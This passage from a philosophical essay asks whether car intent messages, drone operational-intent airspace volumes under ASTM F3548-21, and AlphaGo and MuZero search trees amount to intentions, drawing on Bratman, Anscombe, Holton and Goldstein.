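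Sending objectives, unlike sending plans, can also leave cars unsure what the others will do. A game can have several equilibria, so two cars may know each other's cost functions exactly and still expect different trajectories. For example, if two cars reach a narrow bridge together, it may be an equilibrium for either one to go first, and the cost functions don't determine which one will. Chahine and colleagues acknowledge this problem and cite other work on getting the cars to agree on one equilibrium.

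### When the message is false

A receiver can check a published plan by comparing it with where the sender goes. Checking a cost function is harder, because the receiver must first work out what behaviour the function would produce. Chahine and colleagues give the receiver a short list of alternative cost functions. The receiver solves the game once with the function in the message and once with each alternative, then compares the resulting trajectories with what the cars did. It assigns a higher probability to functions whose trajectories are closer to the observed one.

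If the observed motion is three times as far from the message's prediction as from that of a single alternative, the new evidence gives the message a probability of 1/4 and the alternative 3/4. The receiver takes a weighted average of these and its earlier probabilities. If it initially trusted the message completely and gives the new evidence a weight of 0.6, the message's probability falls to 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.55. A second observation with the same result lowers it to 0.4 × 0.55 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.37, and the receiver starts planning with the alternative.

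Without such a check, a false message can cause collisions. In another overtaking simulation, the slower car announced that it would move right but tried to stay in the left lane. A planner that relied only on the message kept predicting that the slower car would make way, so the faster car bumped it repeatedly and eventually pushed it into the right lane. With the check, the planner switched to the alternative and overtook on the right.

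The main test was a lane merge with random starting positions and some noise in the controls. A car on the motorway announced that it would make way for a merging car. The announcement was true in 100 simulations and false in another 100. Chahine and colleagues ran three versions of the merging car's planner under both conditions. They counted a merge as risky if the cars came within 30 per cent of the collision distance.

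| Merging car's planner | False message: risky | False message: crashes | True message: risky | True message: crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the message | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Uses only two alternatives | 2% | 0% | 4% | 2% |
| Uses the message and both alternatives | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The planner that used everything did best overall, with one risky merge in 200. Its task was easier because one of the two alternatives was exactly the cost function that the untruthful car was using. In the runs with a true message, neither alternative was right, and the planner that had only those two crashed in 2 per cent of merges. Chahine and colleagues also tested the overtaking case with alternatives that were all somewhat wrong. The planner then avoided a collision only when it gave new observations a weight above 0.8.

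These simulations treat the sender's intention as the cost function its solver actually minimizes, which a message can misreport. This function passes a test that the later commands in a plan failed, because changing it before the solver starts may make the car stay in its lane instead of making way. Changing only the message leaves the function the same, though the car may still move differently once others respond to the false message.

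### Declaring a volume of airspace

Drone operators have to coordinate much earlier than drivers do. Two companies that have never been in contact may want the same airspace on the same afternoon, and they need to resolve the conflict before either drone takes off, so messages about the next 16 seconds would come too late. ASTM International, a standards organization, addresses this problem in its *Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM) UAS Service Supplier (USS) Interoperability* (2021), also known as F3548-21. A UAS is an unmanned aircraft system (a drone and its control equipment). A service supplier runs software that helps operators plan flights and exchanges data with other suppliers.

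The suppliers exchange operational intents. Each consists of one or more blocks of airspace with boundaries in latitude, longitude and altitude, and each block has an earliest entry time and a latest exit time. Two operational intents conflict if a block from one and a block from the other share at least one point at the same time. A supplier can check this without knowing how the other drone flies, because the supplier that created that drone's blocks has already allowed for its performance. By contrast, a car that receives a cost function must solve a game to interpret it.

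An area-based intent usually consists of a single block that lasts for the whole flight, and it doesn't need a flight path. An operator might use one for a drone that photographs a quarry, flying wherever the light is best. A trajectory-based intent is a chain of overlapping blocks along a desired path, which is assumed to run roughly down the middle of them. It would suit a delivery. One flight can combine the two, with a path to the site, an area to work in and a path to the destination.

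The blocks have to allow for error. When the drone follows a path, the operator can combine the errors in defining the route, following it and measuring the drone's position, and widen the entry and exit times to allow for wind or a late departure. The drone is more likely to stay inside larger blocks, but they take up airspace that others could use.

Xue, Kuo and colleagues (2024), in *A Method of Compliance for Achieving Target Collision Risk in UTM Operations*, quote the standard's main requirement for constructing these blocks, which is that the drone's actual position must be inside an active operational intent for at least 95 per cent of total flight time. The rule doesn't limit how often the drone replans. On a 20-minute flight, a drone that replans ten times a second computes 12,000 plans. It could change its route each time and still comply, as long as it stayed inside the volume.

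The same rule would let the drone spend one of those 20 minutes outside. Xue and colleagues, who work on the problem for NASA, point out that the 95 per cent figure alone isn't enough to calculate the risk of a collision. A drone that often strays by a metre and one that occasionally strays by a hundred could both meet the requirement. They propose a further requirement specifying the statistical distribution of the drone's positions. Their analysis also suggests that suppliers should leave buffers between neighbouring intents, not just avoid overlap, since drones can leave their volumes.

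### What happens when a drone leaves its volume

F3548-21 gives an operational intent five possible states. The intent becomes Accepted once the supplier has checked it against the latest airspace information and found no forbidden conflict. Operators must plan lower-priority flights around higher-priority ones. Where the regulator forbids conflicts between flights of equal priority, the flight planned first takes precedence. The intent becomes Activated when the operator or its software notifies the supplier that the flight is about to start.

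If the drone leaves the volume, the intent becomes Nonconforming. The supplier adds blocks that cover where it expects the drone to go and notifies the suppliers of nearby flights. Other suppliers must then plan around both the original blocks and the new ones. The intent can return to Activated if the drone goes back into its original volume or enters an updated volume that the supplier has checked for conflicts. If the drone stays outside for too long, or can no longer conform, the intent becomes Contingent. The supplier then replaces the original blocks with an estimate of where the drone may travel. After that, the intent can only move to Ended, when the supplier deletes it.

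The standard notes that the blocks added after a deviation "do not represent actual intent", because operators would generally never intend their drones to leave the declared volume. This closely resembles Anscombe's distinction between the shopper's list and the detective's. When the drone strays, the supplier first treats the flight as what needs correcting, and the drone has to return to an agreed volume, but when the drone isn't where the added blocks predicted, the supplier corrects the blocks. The Clemson messages don't separate these two kinds of correction, since a new plan replaces the old one whether the car has strayed or just found a better plan.

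A declared volume also commits the drone to some extent, which a published plan does not. Suppose the drone's planner finds a route that would save two seconds but cuts across a corner outside the volume. The operator can ask to change the intent, but the supplier must check the new version for conflicts before the drone can use it. This may be a small obstacle in an empty sky, but in crowded airspace another flight's volume may already include the corner, and the drone must then give up the shortcut. The drone's volume also constrains other operators' planning, as the traveller's appointment with his friend constrained his choice of transport.

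Whether the volume causes the drone's movements depends on software that the standard largely leaves to the operator. One planner might treat the edges of the volume as constraints, so that moving an edge before the planner starts could change the route. Another might have no access to the volume and follow a path that the operator had used to work out the blocks. If someone altered the supplier's record in mid-flight, a drone using the second planner would stay on its path, and the supplier would list it as nonconforming.

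The standard's own safety analysis estimates that comparing intents in advance makes mid-air collisions roughly 100 to 1,000 times less likely. The estimate depends mainly on how many operators take part and how often drones stray. It covers only collisions between participating drones, and it rests on assumptions about traffic that was still rare when ASTM published the standard.

### The American rule

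The standard applies only where operators agree to follow it or a regulator requires them to. In August 2025, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed a new Part 108 of its regulations, which would allow routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. Harrison (2026), in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*, reported that the FAA had sent the final rule to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs on 10 July 2026, and that its contents were not yet public. The rule was still under review on 3 December, four days before Congress's deadline, according to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

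It is unclear whether the final rule will give "operational intent" a legal meaning. The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), a notice reopening part of the proposal for comment, mentions traffic-management services but doesn't use the term. The notice is mainly about right of way, so the omission means little. Flying's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* describes a companion Part 146, under which the FAA would certify companies that monitor for potential collisions and make sure drones keep to their flight plans. Under F3548-21, both tasks rely on operational intents, whatever term the final rule uses.

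Under the proposed right-of-way rules, a drone in most low-altitude airspace would have to give way to a crewed aircraft that broadcasts its position, but would have priority over one that doesn't. The crewed aircraft wouldn't need to declare where it was going.

### Are these only conventions for coordination?

A sceptic could object that none of these engineers has found an intention. They needed a word for information about the future and chose "intent", but every conflict check would have given the same result if they had called the drone's volume a reservation. They applied the word to a plan, a cost function and a block of airspace, which might only show how loosely they use it.

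Whatever it is called, however, a declared volume lets other operators arrange their flights around it. Coordination is one of Bratman's two reasons for having intentions, so the volume serves one of the purposes of an intention.

But helping others coordinate isn't enough to make a plan an intention, since sailors also plan around a weather forecast. Someone with an intention is responsible for carrying it out, as Anscombe's shopper is responsible for buying what is on his list. The Clemson car has no such responsibility for its published plans, so they are more like a forecast. The drone and its operator do have this responsibility, because if the drone leaves its volume, they must bring it back or get a new volume approved.

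Mahajan and Zhang build this responsibility into the sender's planning problem. They define an intent as a restricted set of manoeuvres, such as "carry on" and "move to the left lane", to which a car commits for a period. The car must choose its actions from that set, and the receiver assumes it will when making its own plan. As with the drone's volume, many courses of action remain open. For example, a car that has announced a move to the left can still choose where along the road to make it.

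Mahajan and Zhang's simulations also partly answer the sceptic, because they suggest that the restriction was more than a convention about messages. To measure the value of communication, Mahajan and Zhang compared runs in which the merging car received the other car's intent with runs in which it didn't. The other car kept to its intent in both, so the restriction guided its behaviour even when nobody could use it to coordinate. This doesn't establish that the car had an intention in Bratman's full sense, since the program assigned the intent at random and followed hand-written rules to carry it out.

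The sceptic has a better case against the volume if it exists only in the supplier's records. Promising to be at the station at six is different from intending to be there, and a person can do either without the other. If a drone's planner has no access to its declared volume, the declaration resembles a promise by the operator about the drone. The operator may well intend to keep it, but the volume is a plausible candidate for the drone's own intention only if the planner uses it to rule out routes.

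## AlphaGo's search tree: best line, visit counts and values

Drivers and drone operators share their plans so that others can make room for them, but an opponent in a board game will try to spoil any plan she can guess. A game-playing program must therefore also work out its replies to moves that would hurt it. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, did this with a tree search. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to control more of the board than the other. In October 2015, AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none in a formal match. The program is now mainly of historical interest, but *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes in detail what it computed, played and deleted.

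### One simulation

AlphaGo's designers trained its two main neural networks before the match. The policy network gives each legal move in a position a probability, based on what strong human players chose in about 30 million positions. The value network estimates the game's result from a given position, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

For each move a in a position s, the tree stores a prior probability P(s, a) from the policy network, a visit count N(s, a) and an action value Q(s, a). Each simulation updates these records in four phases, which *Spatial State-Action Features for General Games* (Soemers, Piette and colleagues, 2022) describes as standard for MCTS.

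1. Selection. At each level the simulation takes the move with the highest Q(s, a) + u(s, a), where u(s, a) = c × P(s, a) × √(total visits to s) / (1 + N(s, a)). The constant c was 5 in the match against Fan Hui. The bonus u is large for moves that experts would probably play, and it shrinks as a move collects visits. The same formula chooses the moves of both players, each from that player's own point of view.

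2. Expansion. AlphaGo added a new position at the edge of the tree once more than about 40 simulations had passed through the move leading to it. The policy network then supplied prior probabilities for the moves from that position.

3. Evaluation. AlphaGo judged the position at the edge in two ways. The value network gave an estimate v, and a much faster and cruder policy played the game out to the end, with a result z of 1 or −1. The evaluation was the average of the two. If v is 0.2 and the fast game ends in a loss, the evaluation is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.4.

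4. Backup. The program updates the counts and averages along the path. A move with nine visits and an average of 0.1 would now have ten visits and an average of 0.05.

### Choosing the move

When the search ended, AlphaGo played the move with the most visits. Silver and colleagues explain that this is less sensitive to outliers than playing the move with the highest value. To see how much the rule matters, suppose the program has run 1,000 simulations, with values from 0 to 1 that can be interpreted as winning rates.

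| Move | Visits | Value | Value − 1/√visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 0.53 | 0.489 |
| B | 380 | 0.55 | 0.499 |
| C | 20 | 0.58 | 0.356 |

The most-visited rule picks A, and the highest-value rule picks C. The last column subtracts an allowance for uncertainty, which is larger for moves with fewer visits. A rule that uses this lower bound picks B. MCTS researchers call these rules "robust child", "max child" and "secure child", where a child is a position one move further down the tree.

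We have good reason to distrust C's value. After only 20 visits, AlphaGo wouldn't yet have added the position after C to its tree, so it wouldn't have compared any of the opponent's replies. The value would rest on one value-network estimate and 20 fast games played by a policy that matched expert moves only 24 per cent of the time.

The visit counts also have a weakness, because they depend heavily on the policy network's first guess. On AlphaGo's scale from −1 to 1, the values of A, B and C are 0.06, 0.10 and 0.16. Suppose the network gave them prior probabilities of 66.5, 32.5 and 1 per cent. After 1,000 simulations with the visits in the table, the selection formula gives all three moves a score of about 0.235, so the search favours none of them. Their visit shares of 60, 38 and 2 per cent are close to the priors, even though the values rank the moves in the opposite order.

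The match version of AlphaGo searched for longer when the most-visited move wasn't the one with the highest value, as in this example. A related rule, "max-robust child", continues the search until one move has both the most visits and the highest value. If the three values stayed the same, C would be the most-visited move after 10,000 simulations, with about 41 per cent of the visits to A's 33. But C's value would probably change once the program had examined some replies.

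If time ran out at 1,000 simulations, the program would play A although B has a higher value, even after allowing for uncertainty. A is ahead only because the search hasn't yet sent enough simulations elsewhere, and nothing prevents it from doing so. The program therefore isn't committed to A, though it may look that way because it would choose A over a slightly better option. The extra search time also helps B catch up. Adding time is like a person deciding to think for longer before making up her mind, whereas Bratman's question about reconsideration arises after she has made it up.

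### What survives the move

AlphaGo kept the part of the tree below the move it had just played, with all its statistics, and discarded the rest. In the example, playing A discards the 400 simulations through B and C. AlphaGo then continued searching during its opponent's turn.

The opponent's reply determines how much of the tree survives. If he plays the expected reply, which had 60 per cent of A's visits, 360 simulations remain, but only six remain if he plays a reply that the search had visited six times.

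The surviving statistics can affect AlphaGo's next move. Suppose 216 of the 360 simulations went through one reply and 144 through another. The first reply starts the next search 72 visits ahead, and the second must make up the difference before the program will play it. The old plan has more influence here than in an exact MPC solver, which would find the same solution from any starting guess. But the lead consists of earlier evaluations of the same position, so it is more like the measurements that the averaging car stored than the penalty that kept the other car on the right. The program reuses old evidence and adds no penalty for changing plans.

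### The line that Fan Hui didn't follow

The principal variation is the easiest part of the tree to read as a plan. In AlphaGo, it follows the most-visited move at each level. Silver and colleagues show one from an informal game against Fan Hui, with AlphaGo to play as Black. AlphaGo made its move, and Fan Hui replied with a different move from the one predicted. After the game, he said he preferred the predicted move.

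The line therefore failed to predict what Fan Hui would play, though he later thought it was what he should have played. This is unsurprising because the search looks for the moves that are best for White by AlphaGo's own evaluations. The policy network that guides it learned from human games, but AlphaGo has no model of Fan Hui in particular.

Half the moves in a principal variation belong to the opponent, and AlphaGo can't intend those. They are predictions, like the list Anscombe's detective keeps of what a shopper buys. When Fan Hui didn't play the predicted move, the prediction was mistaken, but AlphaGo had not failed to carry anything out. AlphaGo's own moves in the line make little sense alone, because a move that answers a threat has no purpose if the opponent never makes the threat.

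The line also covers very little of the search. If the preferred move takes 60 per cent of the visits at each level, 600 of 1,000 simulations follow the first move, 360 the first two, 216 the first three, 130 the first four and 78 all five, so about 92 per cent leave the five-move line.

The 8 per cent comes from visit shares and isn't the chance that the line will be played. AlphaGo always plays the most-visited move, so the first move is certain once the search ends. The rest of the line happens only if the opponent makes both predicted replies and AlphaGo still prefers the same answers after searching again. As a rough guide to the opponent's replies, the policy network alone predicted 57 per cent of expert moves in positions it hadn't seen. If the line predicted each reply that well, and independently, both predictions would be right about 32 per cent of the time, which would make the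 line a poor forecast but still four times as good as the visit shares suggest.

A person can be in a similar position with a long plan. Goldstein (2016), in *A Preface Paradox for Intention*, begins with the plausible rule that someone who intends one thing and intends another should also intend both together. He compares it with the corresponding rule about belief, which has a well-known counterexample. A historian can believe every claim in her book and still sensibly admit in the preface that at least one is probably false. Similarly, AlphaGo's search favors each move in the line at the point where it comes up, but it would be a mistake to expect all five to be played. Someone could ascribe to AlphaGo an intention for each step without ascribing an intention to follow the whole line.

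More computing power can also change the line. Silver and colleagues ran AlphaGo on a single machine with 48 processors and 8 graphics processors, and on a network with 1,202 processors and 176 graphics processors. The larger version won 77 per cent of the games between them, so the extra search must have changed at least some moves. The later moves in a line are based on fewer simulations than the first, so they probably change more easily.

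### A plan for every reply

A better candidate might be a contingent plan, which specifies an answer to every reply instead of predicting one. The opponent's moves would then be conditions in the plan, and Fan Hui's unexpected reply would have selected a different part of it. People often make such plans, and *Conditional Intentions* (2009) discusses what it takes to carry out an intention with a condition in its content. Someone who intends to take an umbrella if it rains has not failed if the day stays dry. Likewise, AlphaGo would not have failed to carry out its plan just because most of its prepared answers went unused.

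But AlphaGo's tree doesn't contain such a plan. A Go position has about 250 legal moves on average. In the example, 600 simulations pass through A, and a reply enters the tree only if more than 40 of them reach it, so the tree can include at most 14 replies. AlphaGo would have no stored answer to the others. A longer search would cover more replies, but a complete plan soon becomes impossibly large. It needs about 250 answers for AlphaGo's next move and another 62,500 for the move after that.

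Even where the tree contains an answer to the opponent's reply, AlphaGo hasn't settled on it. A person who has decided how to meet a threat can stop thinking about it until it appears, and then act. AlphaGo searches again when the reply comes, and may play a different move. The procedure of searching from the new position and playing the most-visited move covers every reply, and it is a policy in the same sense as the cart's.

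### Do the visit counts measure partial intentions?

Unlike a single line, the visit counts show how far the search favoured B. They can also be expressed as shares of a total, so one might say that AlphaGo had 60 per cent of an intention to play A and 38 per cent of one to play B.

The philosopher Richard Holton has argued that people have partial intentions. The abstract of his *Partial Belief, Partial Intention* (2008), in Holton's *Bibliography*, says that they relate to full intentions much as partial beliefs relate to full beliefs. His main example, which Archer quotes and criticizes in *Do We Need Partial Intentions?*, is someone with badly overdue library books who will lose his borrowing rights unless he returns or renews them today. It would be best to drop them off on his way home from a seminar, but he knows that he may forget and cycle straight past. He could instead renew them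 online, but he would need his laptop and a password that is at home. So he goes to the seminar with the books and the laptop in his bag.

He can't sensibly carry out both plans, since returning the books makes renewing them pointless. If he fully intended both, his intentions would be inconsistent. Yet he seems perfectly rational, and as long as he has both plans, he ought to pack both the books and the laptop. Holton's solution is that he partially intends each. An intention is partial, on this definition, if the person also has at least one alternative intention that serves the same end. Partial intentions, like partial beliefs, don't all have to be consistent with each other.

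Archer examines two ways of describing the cyclist without partial intentions. On the first, he has a single intention, to return or renew the books. That is consistent, but it wouldn't require him to pack both items, because either would be enough. On the second, he intends to return the books, and to renew them if he fails. Archer thinks this has the same problem, because he treats the conditional part as logically equivalent to "return or renew". That seems hasty, because someone who expects that he might forget has a reason to prepare for that case, whatever the logical form of his intention. Archer's own proposal is that the cyclist has ordinary intentions to try. He also objects that Holton's definition describes the kind of case that a theory of partial intentions should explain, without saying what a partial intention is.

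AlphaGo's candidate moves A and B fit the wording of Holton's definition quite well, because they are incompatible ways of pursuing the same end, winning the game. But the cyclist carries his laptop in case his first plan fails, whereas AlphaGo deletes B's 380 simulations once it has played A. Its preparations for different replies to A are more like the cyclist's packed bag, because it keeps them until it knows which it will need. However, they are answers to different situations rather than competing plans for the same one.

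Holton's definition also doesn't explain the visit counts. It makes an intention partial if there is an alternative, whether the alternative has 380 visits or 20. Goldstein's theory in *A Preface Paradox for Intention* is more suitable because it holds that intentions come in degrees, which obey the rules of probability. The degree of an intention is the degree to which someone has the dispositions that go with a full intention.

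AlphaGo's visit shares don't match its dispositions to act, although they add up to one as probabilities must. B has 38 per cent of the visits but no chance of being played if the search stops now, because the rule always selects A. The shares would measure a disposition if the program drew its move at random in proportion to the visits, since it would then play B 38 per cent of the time. But AlphaGo's rule uses only the order of the counts. It plays A in the same way whether A has 600 visits or 990, and it can't take the stone back in either case. By contrast, a person who is only 60 per cent committed to a plan would presumably prepare less for it or abandon it sooner than someone fully committed.

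### Aiming at two targets

Bratman's video-game argument gives another reason not to treat every option an agent pursues as intended. In MIT OpenCourseWare's version, an ambidextrous player has two guns and two targets, and needs to hit only one. He can shoot at both at once, but the game shuts down if he is about to hit both at the same moment. He decides the risk is worth taking because aiming at both improves his chance of hitting one.

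Suppose he hits the left-hand target. He was aiming at it and hit it through his own skill, so he hit it intentionally. If he also intended to hit it, he must have intended to hit the right-hand target too, because his attitude to the two was the same. But he knew that the game wouldn't let him hit both, so his intentions would have been inconsistent, and he would have been irrational. Since his strategy was sensible, Bratman concludes that he didn't intend to hit either target in particular. This is an argument against what Bratman calls the Simple View, according to which doing something intentionally requires intending to do it.

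Someone who accepts partial intentions can relax the demand for consistency and say that the player partially intends to hit each target. Archer's approach suggests a less radical answer, that the player fully intends to try to hit each one. But on any of these accounts, the player's attitude to the right-hand target guides something he does, because he is aiming at it with his right hand.

AlphaGo's simulations of B don't guide any move on the board. They are more like the player's thoughts about which targets to aim at, before he has raised either gun. If even someone aiming at a target needn't intend to hit it, 380 simulations of a move are weak evidence that the program partly intends to play it.

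### Attention or commitment?

The visit counts cause the move. If an engineer swapped the counts for A and B just before AlphaGo chose, it would play B. Erasing the later moves of the principal variation at that point wouldn't affect the choice, so in this respect the counts have a stronger claim to be the intention. But causing the choice doesn't make the count for a rejected move a partial commitment to that move. Votes also cause the result of an election, and votes for the losing candidate don't partly commit the winner's government to the loser's policies.

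Each visit means that the program examined a move once more. Soemers and colleagues describe MCTS as a way of distributing search effort, and a move's share of that effort is easier to understand as a share of attention. A person choosing between two flats might spend most of an afternoon in the one she ends up rejecting, because it was harder to judge. Likewise, the selection formula sends simulations to a move partly because the program has little information about it.

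AlphaGo ran many simulations at the same time, and it would have been wasteful for them all to explore the same line. While a simulation was under way, AlphaGo therefore recorded three imaginary losses for each move on its path, which steered the other simulations elsewhere, and replaced them with the real result afterwards. This made a move look temporarily worse because the program was examining it. Since the imaginary losses served to spread the search across different lines, it would be strange to treat these records as a commitment to particular moves.

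Attention and preference are linked in this kind of search. As simulations accumulate, the bonus shrinks and moves with high values get a growing share of the visits. After a long search, the most-visited move is usually the one the program rates best, which is why visit counts work as a rule for choosing a move. However, this link comes from the selection formula, and some later searches fix their visit counts by a schedule. In those searches, the counts are even less suitable as a measure of intention.

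AlphaGo tried to win throughout the game, but its designers had it resign if even its best move had an estimated chance of winning below 10 per cent. This rule is a condition for dropping a goal, so by Cohen and Levesque's standard the attempt to win is a better candidate for an intention than any line or visit count in the tree. But this attempt can't show the resistance to slightly better options that Bratman looks for, because AlphaGo had no other goal to switch to.

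## Later tree searches: do deep branches and visit counts matter to the move?

AlphaGo's tree consisted of real Go positions, because its designers had programmed in the rules. Its successor AlphaZero, which learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself, also used the rules to work out the position after each move. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which learns its own substitute for the rules. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents MuZero as part of the field's history. Other researchers later removed parts of MuZero's search to see how much each part contributed.

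### A tree without positions

MuZero uses three learned functions. The first turns recent observations, such as the Go board or the last 32 frames of an Atari video game, into a set of numbers called a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and an action, and returns the next hidden state and a predicted reward. The third takes a hidden state and returns a probability for each action and an estimate of future rewards, so it serves the same purpose as AlphaGo's policy and value networks. The search is much like AlphaGo's, but it uses the second function where AlphaGo used the rules of Go.

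In training, MuZero computes the hidden state at the start of a stretch of real play and applies the next five recorded actions. It then adjusts all three functions to bring their predictions closer to the rewards, the later results and the visit shares from the searches at those steps. Training does not require a hidden state to resemble a position. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the agent can "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics that lead to most accurate planning".

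A branch of this tree may therefore describe events that could not happen. MuZero checks the legality of moves only at the root. Further down, it relies on the network having learned to give very low probabilities to moves that never occurred in training. The search can also continue past the end of a game, where the network should repeat the final value. The model returns only one next state for each action, so if a ghost in a maze might turn left or right, a single branch has to cover both cases.

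An impossible branch could still be an intention, since a traveller can intend to catch a train that has been cancelled. A bigger difficulty is how little the branch contains. The cart's plan listed its commands and the positions they should produce. A MuZero branch lists real actions, such as "left, left, up", and the points they should earn, but nobody can read from it where anything will be. An observer could check whether the program made those moves and earned those points, but not whether anything else went as predicted.

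Making the branches readable seems to change the program's behaviour very little. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020), Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues trained some versions of MuZero to also reconstruct the observations from the hidden states, so that in principle someone could decode a branch into a series of screens or joint positions. Across five tasks, these versions usually began to improve sooner, but most of their final scores were about the same.

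### Lines that MuZero wouldn't play

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested the accuracy of the learned model in *What model does MuZero learn?* They trained 30 agents each on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) and Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft), and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. For a given sequence of actions, they compared the total reward the model predicted with the total the sequence would actually earn.

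For sequences from the agent's own behaviour, the error was close to zero over a few steps and grew steadily as the sequences got longer. He and colleagues then ranked every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, and of four in the other tasks, by how likely the agent was to take it. The error was larger for less likely sequences.

He and colleagues also ran a search without the policy network's guidance, giving every action the same prior probability and estimating values by random play inside the model. This search worked to some extent in Cart Pole and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the guidance restored, the search outperformed the policy network alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander but not in Breakout. They conclude that the policy network keeps the search among actions that the model can evaluate. Both searches were deliberately weakened, and the full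 MuZero, with its value network in place, did better than its policy network alone on all three tasks.

These results partly favour the principal variation as a candidate for the intention. It consists of moves the agent is inclined to make, so the model should be relatively accurate about it, at least for the first few steps. The rest of the tree is a poorer guide to what would happen if something forced the agent off its preferred line. But He and colleagues measured errors in predicted reward, and a model can predict a line's reward accurately even if the agent abandons that line after one move.

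### Acting without a tree

MuZero uses its search in three ways. During training, the search chooses the program's actions, and its visit shares become targets that the policy network learns to imitate. After training, the search still chooses the actions. Hamrick and colleagues separated these uses on eight tasks: the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, the small maze game Minipacman, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 9 by 9 Go, and the control of three simulated bodies (Acrobot, Cheetah and Humanoid). They scaled the scores so that an untrained network got 0 and the full MuZero got 100.

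| Where the program used deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (training looked one step ahead) | 46.7 |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7 |
| Setting targets for the policy network | 68.5 |
| Both of these | 90.3 |
| Both of these, and choosing actions after training | 100 |

The program in the fourth row acts without a tree, taking its actions straight from the policy network. Its median score across tasks is still about 90 per cent of the full score. Without search after training, it scored 100.3 in Hero, 94.8 in Cheetah and 88.1 in Sokoban, but only 55.5 in Go and 32.6 in Acrobot, where it has to swing a double pendulum upright.

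Another experiment limited the depth of the tree to one, two, three or five levels, or left it unlimited, with the number of simulations fixed. Greater depth helped in Go, Sokoban, Acrobot and Ms. Pacman, hurt performance in Minipacman and had no detectable effect in the other three tasks. Even in Go and Sokoban, two levels were enough for reasonable performance. However, Hamrick and colleagues varied the depth only during training and then scored the policy network without any search. The experiment therefore measures how much deep branches help the network learn, but not how much they affect a move when the program searches.

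More search after training didn't always help either. In the seven tasks other than Go, the full MuZero scored 7.4 percentage points higher than agents that acted without search, but raising the number of simulations to 625 lowered the median score by 4.7 points. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that the gains in Atari games levelled off at about 100 simulations. In Go, MuZero kept improving with searches up to a hundred times as long as those used in training.

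### What a deep branch contributes

A deep branch can affect the move only through averages. Suppose 30 of 50 simulations pass through the preferred first move and their average value is 0.60. Two of those 30 reach the end of a particular deep line. If those two evaluations had each been 0.3 lower, the average would have been 0.58. That could change the choice if another move was close behind, or send later simulations elsewhere. As in AlphaGo, erasing the line after the search doesn't change the move, so the line is best described as a small piece of evidence for the first move.

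In Hero, removing every branch of the tree left the program's score unchanged, which makes it harder to treat the deep branch as the intention. If the branch were the intention, the program would have lost its intention and played just as well. Equal scores don't prove that the two versions made the same moves, but they suggest that the branch did little to guide play. Muesli (Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues, 2021) matched MuZero's Atari results while acting directly from a policy network, without deep search.

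Training had taken over some of the role of deep branches. A chess player who once studied an opening twenty moves deep may now play its first moves without calculating. Her study helps explain why she plays them, but it doesn't follow that she now intends to play the twentieth move.

The evidence that deep branches matter is stronger in Go and Acrobot, where removing the search clearly changes how the program acts. But these experiments compare searching with not searching, so they don't separate the effect of the deep part of the tree from that of the shallow part. MuZero, like AlphaGo, searches again before its next move.

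### Visit counts as a compromise

In AlphaGo, a move's share of the visits looked more like a share of attention than a degree of intention. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed that the shares also have a more precise meaning. Suppose a position has K possible moves. For each move a, the search has an action value Q(a) and a prior probability P(a) from the policy network. Now choose shares y(a), adding up to one, that maximize

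Σ Q(a) y(a) − λ Σ P(a) ln(P(a)/y(a)), with λ = c√N/(K + N),

where N is the number of simulations and c is the constant from the selection formula. The first sum is larger when high-valued moves get larger shares. The second is a penalty for departing from the policy network, and it becomes very large if a move that the network favours gets almost no share. Mathematicians call such a penalty a regularizer. As N grows, λ shrinks, so a longer search relies more on its own values and less on the network.

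The best shares are y(a) = λP(a)/(α − Q(a)), where α is the number that makes them add up to one. Grill and colleagues prove that the selection formula always sends the next simulation to a move whose current share (counting one extra visit for every move) is no larger than its best share. The visit shares therefore keep moving towards the best ones. If the best shares stayed fixed, then with K moves and N simulations, any move's visit share would differ from its best share by at most (K − 1)/(K + N), which is about 0.2 percentage points for three moves and 1,000 simulations. In a real search the values keep changing, so the best shares that the visit counts follow change too.

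The earlier AlphaGo example fits this result. Moves A, B and C had values of 0.06, 0.10 and 0.16 and prior probabilities of 66.5, 32.5 and 1 per cent. With c = 5, λ is about 0.158 and α about 0.235, and the formula gives shares of 60, 38 and 2 per cent, which match the visit shares. This α is also the score that the selection formula gave all three moves. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026), which builds on this result, describes the best shares as those that make the scores equal.

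The compromise does slightly better overall than copying the policy network's probabilities. Copying them would give an average value of 0.0740 with no penalty, while the visit shares give 0.0772 with a penalty of 0.0017. Given these values and this degree of trust in the network, 38 per cent is therefore the right share for B.

This strengthens the case for reading the shares as partial intentions, and so does MuZero's training. Unlike AlphaGo, MuZero chose its actions at random when it trained on Atari games, with probabilities proportional to n(a)^(1/T), where n(a) is the visit count and T is a setting called the temperature. If T were 1, B's chance of being played would equal its share of the visits, as Goldstein's theory requires.

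However, Schrittwieser and colleagues lowered the temperature to 0.5 and then to 0.25 as training went on. The same counts would give B a 29 per cent chance at the first setting and 14 per cent at the second. If the degree of intention is the chance of acting, it depends on the temperature, which is set outside the tree, as well as on the counts. Drawing actions at random also serves to give the program varied experience to learn from. Someone who tosses a coin to choose between two restaurants has decided to let the coin settle it, and it would be odd to say that she half intends to eat at each.

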